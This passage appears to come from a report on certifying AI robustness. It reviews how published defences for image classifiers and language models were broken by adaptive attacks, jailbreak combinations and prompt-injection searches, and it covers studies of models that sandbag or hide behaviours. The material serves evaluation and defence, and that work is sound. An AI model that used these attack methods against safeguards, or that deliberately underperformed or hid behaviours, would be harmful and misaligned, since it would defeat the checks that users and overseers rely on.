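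The tester first computes the first two indicators on a small random sample, ten images in the experiments, and repairs the gradient if even one image triggers them. The tester then runs the attack on all the images, checks indicators 3 to 5, applies the fixes and repeats the attack on the affected images. If it still fails and none of these indicators explains why, the tester runs the unconstrained attack on the small sample. That attack should succeed, because with no limit it could turn the image into one from another class.

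Software can apply the third fix automatically, and the fourth takes little more than extra computation. The fifth and sixth usually require an expert to redesign the loss.

### Seven defences before and after repair

Pintor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven published defences, most of which other researchers had already broken. The table gives each defence's robust accuracy, as a percentage, on 100 images. The APGD column shows the better result of two runs, one with cross-entropy and one with DLR.

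| Defence | Main faults in the original attack | Original attack | APGD | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Vanishing gradients | 95 | 0 | 1 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Erratic gradients, wrong image returned | 67 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | Erratic gradients, wrong image returned, early stop | 32 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | Only 10 steps | 48 | 0 | 0 |
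| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Steps too small | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| JPEG compression with an extra output layer | Attack computed on a model without the compression | 74 | 51 | 1 |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Early stop, search stuck in the rejection class | 75 | 2 | 3 |

The controls were an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. The attack left the undefended network with 0% robust accuracy and the adversarially trained one with 48%, and no indicator triggered for either.

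A laboratory that already uses a strong automated attack would still benefit from the indicators. APGD's success depended heavily on the loss. Against defensive distillation, robust accuracy was 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR, while against Turning a Weakness into a Strength it was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. DLR also did poorly against Deep Neural Rejection, which gives nearly equal scores to all classes for inputs unlike its training data and so makes the denominator of the DLR formula tiny. At least one indicator triggered whenever an APGD run left robust accuracy more than five points above the repaired attack's figure.

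The sixth indicator may produce false alarms. It triggered on all six other robust models that Pintor and colleagues tested, and they concluded that the published evaluations of those models were unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong, because an attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still search effectively within a small perturbation limit. Five of the six models also came from RobustBench, where other attacks have rarely improved much on AutoAttack's figures. An assessor would do better to treat this indicator as a reason for more testing than as grounds for rejecting a result.

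### Planting a weakness that the attack must find

The indicators can detect only failures that someone has listed. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a test that does not depend on knowing why an attack fails. They modify the model so that every input is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, then run the original attack on it. An attack that misses many of these examples is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

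Most image classifiers have many layers that turn the image into a list of features and one last layer that turns the features into class scores. The test keeps the feature layers, where most defences operate, and replaces the last layer. For each test image, the tester usually draws 999 random images clearly inside the permitted limit and one exactly on it, with each colour value changed by the full amount. The tester then trains a new last layer to put the original and the 999 inner images in one class and the outer image in another.

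If the new layer separates them perfectly, the outer image is an adversarial example by construction, since it is a permitted variation that changes the answer. Otherwise, the tester skips that image. The tester also rescales the new layer so its scores fall in the same range as the original layer's, because the size of the scores alone can defeat an attack.

The test score is the share of modified models on which the attack finds an adversarial example, either the planted one or another. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 images and set the pass mark at 0.95. They also measured how often random guessing succeeds, trying 400 random changes per image. If guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

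If a model has a detector, an attack has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted image must get past the detector. But the detector may hardly react to the modified task, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. In the inverted version, the attack must therefore find an image that changes the answer and sets off the detector.

The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 peer-reviewed defences failed the test. Later attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. For a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack scored 0.04 because the evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze these statistics and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0 and robust accuracy fell from 60.15%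 to at most 1%. For a detector by Yang and colleagues, the original attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one because it did not target the detector. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

All 13 original evaluations were flawed, so the 11 failures measure how well the test detects bad evaluations, but not how often it would reject a good one.

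### Reading a pass and a fail

Suppose an applicant reports 60% robust accuracy, and the assessor runs the applicant's attack on 500 modified models. The attack finds adversarial examples for 310 of them, a score of 0.62, while random guessing succeeds on 40, so the attack fails the test. The assessor can conclude only that the 60% figure is poor evidence of robustness, not that the product is weak, and asks for a better attack.

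The applicant fixes a bug, and the attack now succeeds on 490 of the 500 modified models, a score of 0.98. The assessor then runs the repaired attack on the real product. If robust accuracy drops to 20%, the original claim was wrong, but if it stays near 60%, the claim is more credible. If random guessing had succeeded on 460 of the modified models, the score of 0.98 would have meant little, and the assessor would have had to make the test harder.

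A formula from Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, helps to show how much more credible. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a test finds a problem in an unsafe system, and $q_0$ the probability that it reports one in a safe system. If $n$ independent trials find nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe change as follows:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

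An image that the attack failed to break may still have an adversarial example. An attack can't find an example that doesn't exist, so $q_0=0$. If the planted examples are as hard to find as real ones, $q_1$ is the test score. A failure then multiplies the odds that the image has an adversarial example by $1-q_1$, which is 0.38 before the repair and 0.02 after it. Starting from even odds, the probability falls to about 28% before the repair and 2% after it. Sarkar and colleagues' attack scored 0.04, so its failure would lower the probability only from 50% to 49%.

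These figures are optimistic if real adversarial examples are harder to find than planted ones. The assessor also cannot multiply the figures across images as if each image were a separate trial, because a single flaw can make the attack fail on every image.

### What a pass leaves open

Two of the 13 flawed evaluations passed the planted-weakness test. In one, by Sen and colleagues, the attack worked but was set to move away from the model's predicted class instead of the correct class. When the model had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't reveal this error because the modified model always classifies the original image correctly. In the other evaluation, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the team could not make the test harder.

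An attack that works can also fail the test. Four of the improved attacks scored below 0.95 even though they broke their defences, and two of these came from AutoAttack's collection. An assessor who already has valid adversarial examples can ignore such a score.

The test is harder to build when the defence works through its last layer or the rule that combines its outputs. Zimmermann and colleagues advise rebuilding the same kind of mechanism in the modified model, and they did so for two of the 13 defences. If a laboratory put an ordinary two-class layer on a classifier that has dummy outputs, it would remove the trick that misled AutoAttack, and AutoAttack might then pass the test. The fifth indicator would probably help, because AutoAttack's images change the raw output but not the defence's final answer. The assessor still needs to understand the defence well enough to see which parts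 the test has to preserve.

Both checks could go into a standard, since they consist of published code, fixed settings and numerical thresholds. However, the planted-weakness test lets the tester choose how difficult it is. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing the result with random guessing. An applicant who wants to pass could make the test too easy, so a standard would have to fix the settings or cap the success rate of random guessing. It should also allow for sampling error, because two laboratories could disagree about an attack that scores close to the pass mark. For a score of 0.95 on 500 images, this error is about one percentage point.

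The planted-weakness test works with any kind of attack, including black-box ones, because it only requires checking whether the attack succeeds. The first two indicators require a measurable loss, and the first also requires a gradient. The third is based on keeping the best result found, an idea that applies to any search that proceeds in steps. The indicators also work beyond images. In an attack that had left a Windows malware detector with 26% robust accuracy, Pintor and colleagues found unavailable gradients and discarded successes. They had to adapt the second indicator because the byte values in a program have no natural distance between them.

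### Counterparts for language models

Attacks on language models have similar faults, which can go unnoticed in more places. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GCG, a common white-box attack, uses gradients to choose tokens to add to a harmful request so that the model is more likely to comply. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that mishandling a single whitespace token reduced GCG's success rate against Llama 2 by 28%. The error is invisible in the printed text, so they advise developers to compare the tokens by hand.

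Other token errors create false successes. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a software toolbox for such tests and describes attacks that work only as token sequences no user could produce by typing. Older tools check the added tokens separately and miss cases where they merge with the neighbouring text. Checking the whole conversation revealed further impossible sequences in 94% of 3,000 GCG runs. The toolbox also tests the model after every step, which prevents the silent successes described under the third indicator. It stores the complete token sequences so that another laboratory can replay them.

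The loss is often a poor measure of whether an attack succeeded. Many attacks try to make the model begin its response with a fixed phrase of agreement. If the model would agree in different words, it looks more robust than it is. It may also produce the phrase and then refuse. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. It also resisted other attacks that used the same target phrases, but remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request.

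An attack on an image classifier can be checked against a known correct answer, but for an attack on a language model, someone has to judge whether the reply is harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that translate requests into less common languages. The measured success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the replies were. The team read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

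Repeated attempts make it more likely that a judge's errors will produce a false success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, an attack that collects 90 independent harmless replies has about a 60% chance of at least one false success. These false successes raise $q_0$ in Kaur's formula. If a test reports a problem in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a clean result divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If the rate for safe systems rises to 85%, a clean result divides those odds by only 1.5.

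*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance. The sample contained only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so it was harder to judge than an ordinary mix of replies and provides little evidence about harmful replies that judges miss. The paper also provides a set of difficult cases for testing judges, which a laboratory could use much as it uses planted weaknesses to test attacks. Beyer and colleagues recommend the simpler safeguard of checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence.

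Researchers have also planted weaknesses in language models. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tested whether further training could bring out those abilities without it. As with the planted image, the tester knows of an input that works. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team used such models to imitate systems that deliberately underperform. The testers classified only one of the five models correctly, and two once they could train the models themselves.

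In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. An automated investigator could chat with each model and then make ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. With that tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned it from example conversations, the tool helped much less, and its advantage largely disappeared after the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A laboratory that planted weaknesses in only one way could therefore badly misjudge how well its procedure works.

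## Tailoring an attack to one defence, and how many defences then fail

When a check shows that an attack used the wrong loss or ignored part of the defence, someone has to design a better attack. Tramèr and colleagues documented how experts do this for thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, recording what they suspected, what they tried and what finally worked for each one. Almost all the defences' designers had already run their own adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences substantially below the published figures.

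### How an expert designs the attack

The expert first reads the paper for reasons the defence might still be vulnerable, then studies the code. One of the thirteen defences combined three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a filter, and Tramèr and colleagues learned more from its code than from its theory. While testing it, they noticed that it misclassified an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time by chance. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the defence got it wrong.

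The attacker uses this reading to form hypotheses about where the defence is weak. Even a complicated defence often depends on one or two components, and an attack that targets only those can be simpler and stronger.

Next comes the loss, which Tramèr and colleagues regard as the key to a good adaptive attack. They want it to be consistent, meaning that a higher value always makes for a stronger attack. The designers of one defence, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, had not achieved this. In one version of the defence, every class has its own detector, the class with the highest detector score wins, and the system rejects the image if that score is too low. Let $h_i(x)$ be the score for class $i$ and $y$ the correct class. The designers' attack tried to increase

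$$\max_{i\neq y}h_i(x)$$

Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 2. Raising both by 3 lifts this loss from 2 to 5, but the correct class still wins. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class $t$ at a time and increased

$$h_t(x)-\max_{i\neq t}h_i(x)$$

In the example, this value stays at −3 and becomes positive only when class $t$ wins. The attack then raised the winning score further to get past the rejection threshold. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary images, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

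The expert then chooses an algorithm to increase the loss. Following the gradient is usually best, but a black-box attack can do better when the gradient is useless. If the attack fails, the expert works out why, revises the hypothesis and tries again. All the successful attacks in the study used known techniques, and they were consistently simpler than the defence designers' own adaptive attacks. Simple attacks help because the expert can more easily see why they failed.

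Deciding when to stop improving an attack is a matter of judgement. Tramèr and colleagues thought 37% was close to the true figure because neither the defence nor their attack was complicated, and they saw no sign of a misleading gradient. Doubling the number of steps to 200 and restarting the attack ten times lowered accuracy by only one more point. They acknowledged that this evidence did not prove the figure was close.

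### A worked case: k-Winners-Take-All

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers and passes them through an activation function before the next layer uses them. Xiao and colleagues proposed an activation function in 2020 that keeps the $k$ largest numbers in the list and replaces the rest with zero:

$$\phi_k(\mathbf{y})_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

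If $k=2$, the list (5, 1, 4, 3.9) becomes (5, 0, 4, 0). Raising the last number to 4.1 changes the result to (5, 0, 0, 4.1), so a tiny change sets one number to zero and restores another. After many layers, the model's output changes abruptly even when the image hardly changes. Xiao and colleagues intended this, because it makes the gradient useless to an attacker.

Their best setting kept a tenth of the numbers in each layer. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, they reported robust accuracy of 13.1% for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one.

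Tramèr and colleagues found several gaps in that evaluation. The gradient attacks had taken only 20 to 40 steps, with no restarts. The black-box test used images that fooled a separately trained copy of the network, and such images often don't fool the original. No attack had searched for adversarial images by querying the defended model directly.

They first ran an ordinary gradient attack for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to succeed only by accident, so more steps would not help. They then plotted the model's scores while moving away from an image in a random direction, changing the image by at most 0.1%. The scores stayed almost flat, jumped, and stayed flat again. The gradient at any point reflects only the flat stretch around it and misses the jumps. This suggested they could find a useful direction by measuring the loss over a much wider area.

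The final attack took 100 steps. At each step it sampled 20,000 random points around the current image, in pairs on opposite sides, and combined them into one direction. The points were spread about as widely as the permitted change. Robust accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. (The paper's explanation calls for comparing the loss at different points, whereas its formula averages the gradients there, so anyone who wants to repeat the attack should work from the published code.)

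This required 2 million sampled points per image. AttackBench's budget of 2,000 passes through the model would have covered a tenth of one step.

The defence had also made adversarial training less effective, since adversarial training alone gives the same type of network more than 40% robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues saw this pattern in other defences and attribute it to the attack used during training. If that attack rarely finds real adversarial examples, the model does not learn to resist them.

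### Why the experts thought software could not do this

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. They grouped their methods into six themes, such as simplifying the objective or trying a different search algorithm. The most common theme, attacking the whole defence or something very close to it, applied to only seven of the thirteen.

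This is good evidence that no fixed attack is enough, but not that software could never choose the right attack for each defence. In 2022, Pintor and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of a version of k-Winners-Take-All to 9% using a standard fix for erratic gradients, a problem that had taken insight to solve in 2020.

Different experts can also reach the same attack independently. One of the thirteen defences, *The Odds are Odd*, adds noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores change too much. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that their scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, even with noise, and the defence then detected none of them. Hosseini and colleagues had independently presented a very similar attack in 2019. This is encouraging for a certifier worried about reproducibility, though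 it is only one case.

### The record for image classifiers

Athalye and colleagues came closest to testing every defence of one kind. They examined all nine defences from a major 2018 conference that were presented as robust to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven depended on unusable gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partially. One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack covering more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over those choices and reduced accuracy to 0%. The partially broken defence kept 55% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

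The other two defences used adversarial training, and their published claims held. The standard version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at roughly the 8/255 limit. A variant kept 15% at about half that limit, and its designers had claimed only 16%.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined nine test-time defences, which adjust the input or the model before each answer. They chose an attack for each one. The table names each defence by its first author and gives its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The perturbation limit was 8/255, except for Chen's defence, where it was 2/255.

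| Defence | Reported by its designers | After the tailored attack | Base model without the defence | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfarra | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8 times |
| Wu | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46 times |
| Mao | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407 times |
| Kang | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2 times |
| Hwang | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40 times |
| Yoon | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176 times |
| Qian | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4 times |
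| Chen | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59 times |
| Shi | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518 times |

All nine reported figures were too high. The tailored attack lowered them by 5 to 13 points where the base model was already robust, and by 29 to 53 points where it was not. Four of the five robust base models were more robust without the defence, and the fifth gained nothing from it. Yoon's defence is the main exception, since it kept 33.7% on a base model that had no robustness.

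A certifier could learn a lot from this comparison with little effort. If an applicant has added a new component to a robust model, the laboratory can test the model with the component removed. The certifier should be suspicious of any robustness that appears only when the component is present.

### Fixed prompt sets and language models

Developers often test language models with fixed sets of harmful or misleading prompts. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but the prompts are attacks that worked on earlier models, and developers can train new defences to block them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found twelve defences whose designers had relied on these sets or on automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get help that the model should refuse. Others were meant to stop prompt injection,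 in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads while working for a user, such as an email.

The team built each attack as a loop. Each round proposes new text, scores how well it works, and keeps the best attempts to guide the next round. The proposals can come from a gradient, a second language model or a person. For each defence, the team chose the version of the attack it expected to work best and checked the successes by hand.

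Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but most of the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, failed in 100% of cases. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model against prompt injection, was 2% on a fixed set and 96% under the automated search.

The gap between fixed and adaptive tests also depends on the underlying model. The next table gives results on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can divert a model from office tasks. The search could make up to 800 queries per case. All figures are percentages, and the last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed.

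| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 73 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 59 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 | 39 |
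| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 58 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39 |

A laboratory that used only the fixed attack would have given GPT-5 Mini a perfect score without any defence, although the search succeeded in 75% of cases. The fixed attack also could not separate MELON from PIGuard on Gemini, where their results under the search differed by 18 points. PIGuard resisted best on Gemini, but with it the model completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. A requirement based only on attack success would favour PIGuard despite that loss, so requirements should also set a minimum for ordinary performance.

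With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, below the headline figure of "above 90%". Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these rates.

Tests of the MELON defence provide a rare measurement of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about this mechanism and in 95% with full access to the paper and the code.

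Later work on web agents, models that browse and click for a user, supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, noted that designers usually test defences for these agents with fixed attacks. They instead rewrote misleading pop-ups using feedback from each defence, for at most ten rounds. The attacker knew how the defence worked but could not see its weights. On average, the attacks achieved their final goal in about 92% of cases, both across 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and across 11 for agents that also read the page's code.

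Fixed prompt sets are still useful as a first test. If a model fails on old, public attacks, the certifier has a clear reason to reject it without paying for an expert. Experts then need to test only the models that pass.

### Search, one person and a crowd

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They compared the participants with the automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of the combinations, while at least one participant succeeded on each.

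The 100% figure is the combined result of a crowd of people. If each of 100 people has a 5% chance of breaking a system, and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them broke 75%, about two combinations more than the search, and a difference that small could be luck. The search beat the other two. It also had only one run per combination, and its designers think that several independent runs would have helped it considerably.

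The participants did not know whether they faced a defence, or which one. Their attacks were therefore not fully adaptive by Athalye and colleagues' definition, even though they could watch the model's actions and adjust. Skilled attackers with the design documents might have needed far fewer attempts. So a certifier cannot use the 100% figure to predict what one hired expert would find, which could be more or less than the participants found.

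### Random and expert combinations of known jailbreaks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, more directly compares jailbreaks composed by an expert with jailbreaks drawn at random. The researchers collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced attacker composed another 500 from the same blocks.

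They tested both sets on four leading models, using harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area. Combinations that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that worked on at least half of these went on to the full set of 72. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in any one area.

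| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

An expert combination was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A certifier who used only the random set would still have ranked the models in the same order and failed the same two, so random combinations were good enough for finding badly defended models.

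The two sets' success rates were closely correlated across the ten pairs of weak model and subject area (rank correlation 0.93). Timm and colleagues concluded that the expert had strengthened attacks on the same weak points without finding different ones. That conclusion goes a little too far, because both sets used the same building blocks, and an expert who could invent new ones might have found other weaknesses.

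The expert's set was not adaptive either, because the expert chose all 500 combinations from past experience without tailoring them to any of the models. Timm and colleagues also left out every method that revises an attack in response to the model's answers. They noted that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models but cost too much to run at this scale. The two zeros therefore come from a fixed test, though a large one built with an expert's help. FAR.AI says in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that a model with no universal jailbreak "is not certified secure".

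The zeros are slightly less impressive because the automatic judges missed 23.6% of real successes. They also wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, below the 75% threshold, so the counts may leave out some successful combinations. Timm and colleagues argue that this does not affect the ranking, which seems right given the size of the gap.

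### How far the record generalises

Researchers did not choose these defences as a representative sample, so the results do not show that a good enough expert can break any defence. Tramèr and colleagues selected defences that illustrated different ideas and took only one when two seemed likely to fail in the same way. This was sensible for teaching the method, but it means we cannot use their thirteen failures out of thirteen to estimate the failure rate among all defences. Athalye and colleagues covered a whole category at one conference, but they left out two defences with mathematical proofs.

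Nasr and colleagues likewise excluded systems that fix a plan before the model reads any untrusted text. In most of the cases they chose, an attack on such a system was bound to fail because the text could no longer change what the model did next. These systems may be the strongest defence against prompt injection, but they are less useful. In a 2026 comparison using GPT-4.1, one of them, CaMeL, let no attacks through and completed 42% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 83% for the model without a defence.

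The attackers were also some of the best people in the field. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the 2018, 2020 and 2025 studies, and Florian Tramèr co-wrote the last two. An ordinary test laboratory might break fewer defences, and it would also have less time and computing power. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computation because they wanted to know only whether a defence could fail. A certifier may also need to know how much effort it takes to break one.

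Defences counted as "broken" also failed to very different degrees. Some fell to 0%, while Asymmetrical Adversarial Training kept 37%. Adversarial training largely withstood the attacks in all the studies of image classifiers, either as the defence itself or in the robust base models that Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested.

The record supports a narrower conclusion, that a good score on a fixed test is weak evidence when a defence works in a new way. The score deserves more trust when the defence is a conventional adversarially trained model. A certifier could therefore demand more expert testing for less familiar defences.

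### When designers attack their own defence

Some designers now do much more than run a fixed set of attacks. *Trident* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection that divides the work between three language models. The first plans the task without ever reading untrusted text, the second reads that text but cannot act, and the third writes rules for the task using only trusted information. An ordinary program, the reference monitor, checks every output against those rules and refers some actions to the user for approval.

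The designers attacked Trident with an automated search and with three kinds of attack aimed at its mechanisms, including one meant to flood the user with approval requests. They used GPT-4.1 on their own benchmark, whose tasks require the model to act on what it reads. The figures below are attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | Trident, every request approved | Trident, user rejects requests that show the attack |
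|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest prepared attack | 79.6 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Automated search | 80.0 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Strongest attack designed for Trident | Not compared here | 10.0 | 0 |

This self-test is better than most because the designers ran the same search on an undefended model, which shows that the attacks could work. They also published an attack that did better against their defence than any attack prepared in advance. With a real user, these attacks would probably succeed between 0% and 10% of the time, depending on how carefully the user reads the requests.

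The automated search was fairly light, however. It ran for ten rounds, each trying three new templates on eight cases, for a total of 240 trials across 30 cases, whereas Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries for a single case. The search also did no better than the strongest prepared attack on either Trident or the undefended model, so it may have added little adaptation. The improvement came from people who understood the design. The designers chose older models because newer ones already resist the standard attacks and would have hidden the effect of the defence.

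Designers' past tests of their own defences give reason for caution. Many designers of the thirteen defences from 2020 reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its designers tested it thoroughly with several kinds of attack, but did not average the gradient over the random deletions. When Tramèr and colleagues did, accuracy fell from 35% to 15% for the ordinary model and from 50% to 32% for the adversarially trained one.

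Designers have little reason to exaggerate a successful attack on their own defence, so a certifier can usually accept such a result once someone has replayed it. An unsuccessful attack deserves less weight, because designers can easily miss the same problems when testing a defence that they missed when building it. Self-testing is still worth requiring, because designers know their system best and a list of the attacks they tried saves an outside expert from repeating them.

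Unlike most of the broken defences, Trident also has computer-checked proofs about its reference monitor. They guarantee that every action the system takes complies with a root policy set by the administrator. They also bound how much untrusted text can influence the plan. If the monitor lets through $\beta$ bits of answers about the text and $\sigma$ bits of feedback, an attacker can choose among at most $2^{\beta+\sigma}$ courses of action.

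How useful that limit is depends on the budgets. In the experiments, the designers set the budgets so high that they never took effect. The median run used at least 19 bits of answers and 5 bits of feedback, and $2^{24}$ is about 17 million. The low success rates therefore came from the policies, user approval and keeping text away from the planner. An outside tester should concentrate on what the proofs leave open: gaps in the root policy, false statements in the text that the planner treats as true, users who approve the wrong request, and software that the designers have not verified.

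## Handing the tailoring to software

Yao, Bielik and colleagues partly automated adaptive attacks in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), a year after Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that nobody could automate them. They observed that experts mostly combine existing techniques. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack or A3, stores these techniques as building blocks and searches for the combination that works best against a given defence. Language-model agents have since taken over further steps, such as reading a defence's code and writing new attack programs. Automation matters to a certifier because a laboratory can restart software from the same point with the same budget, which it cannot do with an expert.

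### Searching over known techniques

A3 can choose from eight attack algorithms, including APGD and NES, which samples many points around the image to find a useful direction in which to change it. It pairs them with five loss formulas, each in several variants. It can also make the network easier to attack by deleting a layer or replacing a component with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. A3 then tests the resulting images on the original defence.

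The search starts with the network, where A3 runs APGD with each possible deletion and substitution and keeps the most useful one. A3 then proposes 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss, using the results so far to decide what to try next, and runs each on 100 images. It runs the best 16 on 200 images and the best 4 of those on 400, and the winner becomes the first attack. This takes 11,200 single-image runs, compared with 25,600 for running all 64 combinations on 400 images. A3 then repeats the search twice on images that have survived so far, which gives a sequence of three attacks.

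Yao and colleagues compared A3 with AutoAttack on 24 defences. On ten of them, robust accuracy was 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points lower under A3 than under AutoAttack. On the other 14, A3's attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack's and typically twice as fast. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for five of the defences.

| Defence | AutoAttack | A3, standard budget | A3, larger budget |
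|---|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.6 | 39.5 | 26.9 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained, limit 4/255 | 64.9 | 63.6 | 17.7 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, ordinarily trained, limit 4/255 | 19.8 | 11.1 | Not run |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 6.3 | 3.1 | Not run |
| Adversarially trained model by Gowal and colleagues | 62.8 | 62.8 | Not run |

The second row shows how much A3's result can depend on its time limit. By default, A3 allowed each attack at most three seconds per image, and it did barely better than AutoAttack. When the team raised the limit to 30 seconds, accuracy fell to 17.7%, probably because slow algorithms such as NES could then run within the limit. With the longer limit, the search took 26 hours and the attack another 38 on one graphics card. An operator could not have told from the first result that the extra time would be worthwhile.

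A3 can sometimes find a strong attack without the technique an expert would use. Tramèr and colleagues had broken k-Winners-Take-All with NES. When Yao and colleagues removed NES from A3's building blocks, A3 found a different attack that was nearly as strong, leaving the adversarially trained version with 2.31% accuracy at the 8/255 limit.

Still, these tests favour the tool somewhat. Its building blocks come from attacks on earlier defences, and three of the ten large gains were on existing models to which the team had added familiar components. Attacking a new kind of defence may require a block that A3 lacks. For example, A3 could not have deleted CrossMax from Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It deletes only layers whose input and output have the same dimensions, and CrossMax combines many sets of scores into one. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the search space is incomplete and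 expect experts to keep inventing new types of attack.

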